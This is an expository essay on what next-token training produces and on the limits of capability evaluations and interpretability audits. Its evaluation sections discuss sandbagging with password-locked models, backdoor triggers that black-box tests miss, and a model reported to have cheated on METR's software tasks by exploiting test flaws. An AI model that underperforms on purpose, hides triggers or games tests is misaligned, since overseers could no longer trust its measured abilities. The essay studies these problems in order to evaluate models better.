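In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and it could end the second line with "rabbit". The hidden states at the line break contained a component for "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed this component, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. When they inserted a component for "green", the model could end the line with "green", even though it did not rhyme with the first line.

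In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that this evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, using 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families. To change a planned rhyme, they took the average hidden state at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They then added the result to the hidden state of one token at the end of a new first line. In nearly all the models, this produced the intended rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without this change.

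A changed rhyme does not by itself show planning. In most of the models, the method worked well only on the last word of the first line, typically in the lower layers. There it may only change how the network represents the word it has just read, so that the model later uses that altered representation and rhymes with "pain". The words leading up to the rhyme provide better evidence. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had been leading towards that rhyme. The same was true of lines written under the changed rhyme.

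Two attention heads account for much of the effect in Gemma 2 9B. They attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break after it. In four couplets, copying their outputs from an altered run into an ordinary one reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect on the next word. The heads mattered mainly near the end of the second line.

The researchers also changed models' planned answers to questions. When they steered a model from "eye" to "heart", it more often wrote "a" instead of "an" before the noun, and such changes appeared in all 23 models. This task relied on different attention heads from the earlier one, so the two tasks did not share a single planning mechanism.

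These models prepare for words they have not yet written, as pre-caching would allow. But a planned rhyme is one word at a known place, usually less than a line away, and neither study shows a model comparing several ways to reach a distant goal.

### Counting characters and adding numbers

Alexander's example of the line-break mechanism in Claude comes from a task that is plainly next-token prediction. If the earlier lines of fixed-width text have at most 60 characters, the current line has 54, and the next word is "elephant", then the next token should be a line break, because the word and the space before it would take nine more characters.

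Because tokens do not come labelled with their lengths, the network has to learn how long each one is, add up the lengths, estimate the line width from earlier lines, and compare the total with that width. The mechanism, which uses a helix and a rotation, is close to an algorithm because the count depends on the lengths of the words and not on which words they are. It is not evidence that the same network adds numbers equally well.

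Arithmetic seems to work differently. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues that found another "bag of heuristics" in a model doing mathematical tasks. In the sum 47 + 36, for example, one rule might favour answers from 78 to 87 when the two numbers are near 47 and 36, and another might favour answers ending in 3 when the last digits are 7 and 6. Neither rule adds the two numbers, but together they pick 83, the only number in that range that ends in 3.

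The column addition taught at school works for numbers of any length, unlike the two rules above, which do not help with twenty-digit numbers. A test of only two-digit sums could not distinguish these methods, and next-token training on such sums would reward them equally.

### A taxi map that may or may not be there

Vafa and colleagues (2024) also trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each text gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or southwest. One set of routes used shortest paths, a second used shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and a third used random walks. On new pairs of places, the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

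This does not prove that the network has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board. Two different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills in one but not the other.

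They therefore tested longer continuations. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and are headed for the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test checks whether the network finds the continuations that are possible from one place but not another.

| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
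|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on both new tests. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, which had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate produced a far better map. When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of the turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 66%.

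In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the hidden states of the random-walk network and came to a different conclusion. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network had learned the streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, supplied a turn, and measured which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct intersection's pattern grew most for 76.6% of the streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. The network also has what they call a goal compass, which records the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant places.

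Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to overlap among the patterns for 4,516 intersections, which share a small part of the hidden state. When a long route is still far from its destination, a situation that training almost never included, the signal for the current position weakens and the pattern for a different intersection can become stronger than the correct one. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference restored much of the performance. In the compression test, the hidden states indicated the correct shared intersection for all 146 pairs of routes examined, including the 94 that failed.

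This is strong evidence that a network with a good map can still produce bad routes. But some of the criteria are generous. In one test, the researchers changed the network's recorded position to a place next to the destination and counted an intersection as a success if this worked in at least one suitable example. The detailed analysis is of the random-walk network, which had done best in the original tests, so it does not show that the shortest-path networks also have a good map. An impossible turn still appeared in 8.5% of the long rides that the researchers generated.

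### Orbits without gravity

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance:

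$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The predicted forces were inaccurate. Symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, found a different law for each sample of solar systems, including one in which the force depends only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. It found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

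That comparison is somewhat uneven, because the transformer had to infer the masses from positions, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. But this can't explain why the formulas also got the effect of distance wrong. A better explanation is that the task never required computing forces. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse. If a network can continue ellipses accurately, as Kepler did decades before Newton explained them, learning Newton's law would not improve its predictions.

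In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found another obstacle. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, with no indication that neighbouring bins were close together. The network learned this geometry only roughly, which makes distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. They report that a transformer with a long context then learned to fit ellipses, while one restricted to the most recent positions learned to represent forces.

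Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives a planet's next position from its last two:

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,r_t}{|r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

Here r is the position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The last term is the effect of gravity. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can continue the curve, but this term is much more useful to a network that sees only a few positions. Both networks were trained to predict the next position, so the length of the context determined which physics they learned.

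Vafa and colleagues (2025) also tested what game-playing networks carry over to new tasks. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each Othello board, trained a network on a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to games that reached the same board. A transformer that had learned to predict moves did no better at this than one without that training, and it was more likely to give different boards the same label. The boards it labelled alike tended to have the same legal next moves.

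The probes show that the network also represents the rest of the board, even though this result seems to suggest that a next-token objective leaves it with only next-token information. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar hidden states that a probe can still tell apart. With only a few examples, a network may learn a rule based on the most prominent differences in its hidden states and miss the finer ones. The similarity even helps the taxi network when it confuses two intersections, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the right one.

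### One objective, both kinds of mechanism

The evidence for general structure is strongest for representations. Networks trained only on sequences represent board states and positions on a map, and interventions show that they use these representations. The evidence for shortcuts mostly concerns how a network calculates or uses what it represents. The Othello network computes its accurate board representation with many pattern detectors, and the taxi network loses track of its position on a map that it has learned well. A single network can contain both a world model and heuristics, so asking which one a whole network has is a poor question.

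Nobody could have predicted these findings from the loss. The taxi networks trained on varied shortest paths and on random walks both had 1.5 billion weights and the same objective, but the first scored 0.24 on the distinction test and the second scored 1.00. Random walks visit places and make turns that efficient routes avoid, so a network trained on them incurs a higher loss if it does not track its location. There were also about three times as many random walks, so their variety may not fully explain the difference in scores.

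The objective still has some influence. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, researchers trained a network on the same random walks but also had it learn to predict its next hidden state. The map they reconstructed from its routes was visibly closer to the real one.

### From small networks to current models

The Othello network has about 25 million weights, and the largest taxi network has 1.5 billion. Each learned one kind of sequence from scratch, with no text and no reinforcement learning. These networks are useful because researchers know the true board or map. They show what next-token training can produce, but not how often a large model trained on varied text relies on shortcuts.

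Some results do extend to language models. Maar and colleagues found that planning was stronger in larger models and in those further trained to follow instructions. Garg re-examined published probes of Meta's Llama 2 models, where the models appear to represent the locations of named places. Spelling alone predicts the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61, because names indicate languages and regions, but the probes predicted them much more accurately. For places in New York City, the probes' scores were no better than spelling could explain. Similarly, the text of the conversations could explain the scores of probes that seemed to detect a user's age or education in the model's hidden states.

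In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on the compression test because it often accepted different further clues after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. That result is hard to interpret now, because Beckmann and colleagues showed that a network can fail this test while representing the shared state correctly, and because GPT-4 is several generations old.

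Claude 3.5 Haiku is also old by 2026 standards, and its successors have had far more reinforcement learning. That training could strengthen general mechanisms, add new shortcuts, or move computation from the forward pass into written text. When a model writes out its calculations, shortcuts like those in the arithmetic study matter mainly for the small steps between the written ones and for any sums it still does without writing them out.

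## What capability evaluations can establish

One successful proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, but a failed attempt does not on its own show that the model can't, since it might have succeeded with another prompt, more room to write or a better tool. Capability evaluations therefore put a lower bound on what a system can do, while people who use them to judge safety mostly want an upper bound.

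*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines capability evaluations as producing an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors that the model inserts into company code per month. Evaluators can't let a model insert real backdoors, so they build a similar task, elicit the best performance they can on it, and extrapolate to the deployment. The upper bound therefore depends on the evaluators' confidence in their elicitation and extrapolation as well as on the test score.

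### Why a capable system can fail

An evaluator may have tried too few inputs. A tax calculator that goes wrong only on 29 February will pass most tests, and the same can happen with any program whose inner workings the tester can't see. This problem does not depend on the training objective.

The harness may also have given the model too little memory or too few forward passes. These limits come from the architecture and the loop that runs the model, since a single pass has a fixed depth and longer calculations need somewhere to store intermediate results.

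The training objective matters most when elicitation is weak. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting what a particular writer would put next, mistakes included. A model that continues a weak student's exam script well will write weak answers, even if it could write better ones. Redwood Research lists imitation of humans among the reasons that models underperform, because a model may write what a person would say in reply to an instruction instead of working out how to carry it out. Later training to follow instructions should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

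Finally, a model may perform below its ability because it has learned to avoid harmful tasks, because someone trained it to underperform, or because it is deliberately hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Pretraining does not reward low test scores, since the model's own outputs never enter the loss. A tendency to underperform would have to come from later training or from behaviour the model learned to imitate.

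The training objective doesn't rule out abilities in advance, so evaluators whose tests are inconclusive need another reason to believe an ability is missing.

### Rare conditions and random tests

Suppose a model does something dangerous only under a condition that arises once in 100,000 uses. An evaluator who runs 10,000 random tests will miss it completely with probability

$$(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.905$$

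The model has a 90% chance of passing every test. If people then use it ten million times a day, the condition will arise about 100 times a day.

To encounter a condition of frequency ε at least once with probability 1 − η, an evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests. If ε is 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance and 460,000 for a 99% chance. By the same formula, after 10,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate in this example.

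These figures assume that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the evaluator recognises a failure when it occurs. An evaluator who guesses the condition correctly may need only one test. But if real use differs from the test sample, even 300,000 tests may not be enough.

### Two preprints on the limits of testing

A black-box evaluator sees a system's outputs but not its internals. In a preprint from February 2026, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives lower bounds on how wrong such an evaluator's estimate of risk can be. The bounds concern a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except under some trigger condition. Let ε be how often the trigger occurs in testing, δ how often it occurs in deployment, and L how much worse the model's average loss is when it occurs. For an evaluator who runs m random tests, the expected error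 in the worst case is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. Suppose snow falls on one test drive in 100,000 but on half of a customer's drives. One version of the car always fails in snow and another never does, so the customer's failure rate is either 50% or zero. After 10,000 test drives, the formula gives 0.5/4 × 0.905 ≈ 0.11, so any method of estimating the failure rate will be off by an average of at least 11 percentage points for at least one version. The true minimum is about twice that, because when it doesn't snow on any test drive, the two versions produce identical results, and a guess of 25% is off by 25 points either way.

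This result applies only to random tests, but a real evaluator can choose each test based on earlier answers. For that case, Srivastava places the trigger at random, so that every input has the same probability ε of setting it off, however the evaluator chooses. The bound becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about two in a million for the numbers above. It is this small because random placement makes the trigger as rare in deployment as in testing. The theorem therefore does not show that a skilled evaluator will overlook a large risk.

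The risk becomes large again if, as Srivastava assumes, the people who deploy the model hold a cryptographic secret and use it to produce inputs that set off the trigger. An evaluator without the secret then has almost no chance of finding such an input. This result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and Srivastava acknowledges that it fails if the evaluator can compute the function the model uses to check for the trigger.

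Srivastava also argues that looking inside the model avoids these limits, but the supporting theorem assumes that the evaluator has samples from deployment, which the black-box evaluator did not have. Anyone with such samples could run the model on them and count the failures. By the inequality Srivastava uses, about 740 samples would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The theorem's proof also contains abandoned calculations and a correction to its own earlier statement. The formula for random tests is sound, but all of these bounds concern worst-case models. Srivastava does not claim that typical trained models contain hidden triggers.

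A second preprint, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026), examines the evaluator's limits by considering which inputs an evaluator or a model can tell apart. A model can hide distinctions that it draws, but it cannot give different answers to inputs that it can't tell apart. Suppose an evaluator's thermometer reads whole degrees. A model whose thermometer reads tenths of a degree can round its answers, and the evaluator will see nothing unusual. But a model whose thermometer reads only multiples of five has to give the same answer at 21 and 22 degrees, and an evaluator who tries both will notice.

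Mahran turns this into a theorem about an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it can't tell apart from that input. A model can pass on every input only if it makes every distinction the evaluator makes. It may make many more, but no other test this evaluator can grade would reveal more about how finely the model discriminates. Behaviour therefore gives a lower bound on the distinctions a model makes, but no upper bound. A more discerning evaluator raises the lower bound, but more effort to elicit the model's abilities does not.

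No evaluator can tell a weak model from a more capable one that imitates it exactly, because both give the same reply to every prompt. Mahran concludes that inferring a lack of ability from behaviour alone requires assuming that the model is cooperating. Treating failures as a sign of concealment makes the problem worse, because it leads evaluators to suspect models that really are weak and to clear a perfect imitator.

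The conclusion about exact imitation seems right, though it is close to true by definition. The other results are narrower than they sound. The theorems assume that a model carries no memory from one test to the next, and detecting a weaker model requires the evaluator to try every relevant input. They also concern whether a model can tell inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task but far from sufficient. For example, a program that copies its input passes the echo test without being able to do anything else. Finally, Mahran proves that a sharper model could imitate a weaker one in the sense that a suitable rule for its replies exists, but not that a real network could compute that rule or would ever learn it.

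### Bringing out abilities by further training

Both preprints treat the model as fixed, but an evaluator with access to the weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model, so Mahran's result about imitation does not cover it.

To test how well elicitation works, researchers need models with known abilities, so they train a model to perform badly unless its prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced this method because simple prompts often fail to bring out everything a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have repeatedly found unsuspected abilities in models, sometimes long after release. According to Mahran's summary of its results, prompting recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice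 questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered them in one type of model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests, and a second team had to identify which ones. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the second team classified one model correctly. It missed one of the underperformers and wrongly flagged all three models that had not been trained to underperform. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

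Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying which models were underperforming on purpose. A single correct demonstration of a test question restored both underperforming models to their full scores, but demonstrations from other tests did not. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't doing this, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. In either case, the higher score is the better estimate of what a model can do.

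Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance which researchers install directly may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals. Both of their underperforming models also came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

Fine-tuning may not always be necessary to elicit hidden capabilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the hidden and honest scores of eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Their method changes a model's activations but not its weights, and needs only two to five pairs of examples.

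Models that nobody has trained to hide anything also improve after surprisingly little training. The 2025 conference paper *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, about two or three lines of text. It is hard to see how a new skill could fit into that space, so the pretrained model must already have had most of what the skill requires.

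### Telling elicitation from teaching

The amount of training that an ability requires may show whether the model lacked the ability beforehand. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure this with the ordinary prediction loss. The researchers train the model on examples one after another and record how many bits of loss it incurs on each new answer before training on it. They then subtract the loss that the final model incurs on the same answers:

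$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_n(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

Here $p_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples, $p_n$ is the final model, and $y_i$ is the correct answer to question $x_i$. The result, the excess description length, measures how much information about the task the model absorbed from the examples.

Suppose a model can multiply but writes its answers in words when the test expects digits. Its loss might be 10 bits on the first example and, after it learns the format, 0.1 bits on each later one, for an excess of 9.9 bits. A model that can't multiply might lose 10 bits on each of the first 1,000 examples before it learns how and reaches the same final score, for an excess of 9,900 bits.

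*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, applied this measure to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar standard. A few bits from a single example were often enough for a model to reach much of its best performance.

Counting the training examples a model needs to reach a useful level of performance is one of the few methods that could provide positive evidence that an ability is absent. If a model needs thousands, it probably didn't have the ability at the start. But the count also depends on the examples and on gradient descent. Examples that give the answer without the steps could produce a high count even for a model that would have done well with better ones, as the failures to learn parity from answers alone suggest.

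According to Redwood Research, fine-tuning can support an upper bound on a model's capability only if whatever makes the model underperform on the test also occurs on the training tasks, the training signal penalises it there, and the training then removes it. If evaluators split ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing, for example, a model might underperform on just one of the five test tasks, and training on the five training tasks might not affect that.

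Human demonstrations can also be a poor guide to a model's best performance. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. Training such an agent to work as a person does might make it worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the model find its own approach, but it requires a reliable way to score the results and at least occasional success to learn from.

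### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They cover two harnesses and six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

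| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between requests. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. With this extra memory, Astra scored higher at no reasoning effort than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its best score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

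OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that such settings greatly affect scores.

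ARC Prize now reports both figures because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games there. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Readers who confuse the two will misjudge progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, both on the Standard harness.

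An evaluator who had run only the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5%. That score would have been a correct lower bound, but anyone who took it for a ceiling would have been wrong by more than 80 percentage points. The weights and the training objective were the same throughout. The 99.9% is not a ceiling either, because winning nearly every game as efficiently as the scoring allows doesn't show how much harder a game the system could win.

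### One model with three time horizons

A score also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. METR, a research organisation that tests leading models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating meant exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model obtained source code that revealed the expected answer.

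| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

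When a model gets the expected answer by exploiting a flaw, the attempt doesn't show whether the model can do the task. Counting it as a success would therefore overstate the model's ability at software work, while counting it as a failure may understate that ability. The attempt does show that the model can find and exploit flaws, which may matter more for safety than the task itself. Even to establish a lower bound on the model's ability, someone has to check how it succeeded.

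METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and development. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. METR's confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

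### Arguing that a system lacks an ability

An evaluator can make an upper bound on a model's capability much easier to defend by limiting it to a particular harness and budget. For example, an evaluator might report that a model solved none of 500 tasks in a given harness, with ten attempts at each task, a million tokens per attempt and fine-tuning on 16 demonstrations. If the tasks are a random sample, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model would solve fewer than about 0.6% of similar tasks under those conditions. The claim has to include the number of attempts, k, because the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) rises with k.

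Such a claim is useful to a developer who keeps the model on its own servers, controls the harness, and can repeat the tests whenever better prompts, tools or training methods appear. To cover misuse by outsiders, Redwood Research suggests comparing the testers with the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time testers probably has more skill and labour than any lone terrorist, so if the team can't get dangerous help from a model, the terrorist probably can't either. This argument is much weaker for a model whose weights are public, because no test team can match everyone who might work on it in later years.

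Forecasts from past models can support an evaluation's conclusions. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, in line with the trend from earlier models. METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or models that copy themselves and operate on their own. It extended this judgement to the new model partly because it saw no changes in architecture, training incentives or access to tools that would affect those risks.

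Stating these conditions makes the forecast easier to check, since a new kind of memory or a different training method would be a reason to stop relying on it. A trend can still break without obvious warning. On the Standard harness, two successive OpenAI models had best scores of 7.8% and 62.7%, and ARC Prize described Astra as a step change in capability. Redwood Research points out that a model well below the trend might be underperforming, but many abilities improve too irregularly for a low score to be strong evidence of that.

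The firmest upper bounds come from information a system lacks. Suppose that after training a model, a developer creates a random 128-bit key and never gives the model access to it. The model's chance of guessing the key in one attempt is 1 in 2¹²⁸, however capable it is. Mahran proves more generally that if a system cannot tell two inputs apart, and no answer is correct for both, it will get at least one of them wrong. A harness that deletes old messages creates such pairs, because two games that differ only in the deleted part look the same to the model unless it saved a note about the difference.

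This kind of bound applies to the whole system, and a change to the harness can remove it, as happened when OpenAI replaced deletion with condensed summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol. Bounds based on the depth of a forward pass have the same weakness, because a model can get around that limit with a chain of thought. A developer can more easily withhold a resource that a task requires, such as the password to a payment system, and then test whether the model can obtain it some other way. But those tests have the same limits as any others, so the bound still depends on the developer's reasons for thinking that the model has no other way to obtain the resource.

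## What interpretability audits can establish

An interpretability audit can show that a network contains a particular mechanism and that changing it changes the network's behaviour. It is much harder to show that the network contains nothing else, which an auditor must do to rule out a hidden objective. The training objective helps little with either task because, as Barez and colleagues note, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

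### Equal behaviour, different mechanisms

Two systems can produce the same outputs but compute them differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example with two networks of four noisy on-off units. In one network, each unit reads the other three, so signals loop back, while in the other, signals pass along a chain and never return. An experimenter who sets the input and reads only the output two steps later can't tell the networks apart, however many trials she runs, because the output probabilities are identical. If she also records one unit in between, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

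Trained language models differ in similar ways. He and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture. The five were trained with the same recipe and differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices. Each model had to finish a sentence by naming the right person. In one example, Mary and John go shopping, and John then hands a drink to someone. The right answer is Mary, because her name has appeared only once. All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time.

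To find which attention heads carry the answer, the researchers ran each model on a second sentence, the donor, which repeated Mary's name instead. They copied the outputs of a few heads at the last token from the donor run into the original run, and counted a success if the model then preferred the donor's answer. Succeeding more than 90% of the time took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. At a 95% threshold, some of those five needed two heads and some needed three. The five models had the same objective, data and architecture, so these three factors together do not determine even the size of the circuit.

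The size can also change during training without visibly affecting accuracy. In one of the five models, the number of heads needed at 95% went from two to three and back in the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

### Several explanations of one network

Several explanations can also fit a single network. Suppose a small network computes the exclusive or of two bits. One auditor describes it as checking for "at least one, but not both", and another as checking for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both descriptions give the right answer on all four inputs, and a network with spare units may contain parts that match each of them. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible circuits in small networks, and all of these circuits passed the usual tests.

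If two separate circuits can each produce a harmful behaviour, an auditor who acts on an explanation that identifies only one of them may disable that circuit and leave the behaviour intact.

Stricter rules can reduce the ambiguity. In each of the five retrained GPT-2 models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90% threshold. But each pair is unique only for that choice of component, intervention and threshold. An auditor who studied individual neurons, or raised the threshold to 95%, could get a different circuit from the same weights.

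### Causal abstraction

Some researchers look for a small set of components that produces a behaviour and then try to interpret those components. Others start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Causal abstraction is the main theory behind the second approach. The auditor writes down an algorithm with named variables, proposes where the network stores each variable, and changes a variable in both the algorithm and the network. If the two outputs keep matching, the algorithm counts as a description of the mechanism. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for the field, which should keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internals.

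Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a serious weakness in causal abstraction. One of their examples is the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for such sentences uses one inner variable to record whether the first or the second name is repeated, then outputs the other name.

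To test whether a model uses this variable, the auditor runs it on a donor sentence with the opposite order and transfers the variable into the original run:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{donor}})_{S},\ \phi(h_{\text{original}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Here h is a hidden state, and φ is an invertible map that rearranges it so that the coordinates in S hold the variable. The auditor replaces those coordinates with the donor's and converts the result back into a hidden state. The model should now answer "Kristi". The usual score is the percentage of swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

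Researchers normally require φ to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that every layer retains enough information to identify the input, that each layer can be set to produce any given output, and that the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

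An unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself. Since a hidden state identifies the input, the map can recover the input, calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. The network only has to retain the input and output the result. The same problem arises with a nonlinear probe that computes an Othello board itself rather than reading it from the network.

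This matters in practice because the maps are easy to train. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, but only the models with 160 and 410 million had learned the task. When φ was a neural network, it reached a score of 100% even on untrained models with random weights. A linear map came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model with 410 million weights.

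That difference suggests that linear maps measure what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have performed part of the computation themselves. Some evidence suggests that networks store some variables nonlinearly, and an auditor who allows only linear maps could miss those variables.

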